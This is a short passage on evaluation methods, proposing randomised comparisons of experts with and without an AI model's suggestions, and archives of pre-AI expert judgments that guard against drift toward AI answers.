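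An evaluator could randomly divide a set of cases between experts who see the model's suggestions and experts who don't. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the suggestions influence the experts who see them. This need not cost much, since about 100 cases are often enough for the tests by Calderon, Omar and their colleagues. An AI judge could still do most of the routine scoring on the criteria where it has matched the panel.

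Experts who use AI every day may come to judge as it does, even when they serve on a panel without it. Professions should therefore also keep sets of cases that experts judged before AI tools were common, with their original answers and reasons. When the written rules change, someone will have to update those answers. If experts now answer differently and no rule has changed, the profession can examine the reasons and decide which practice to keep.
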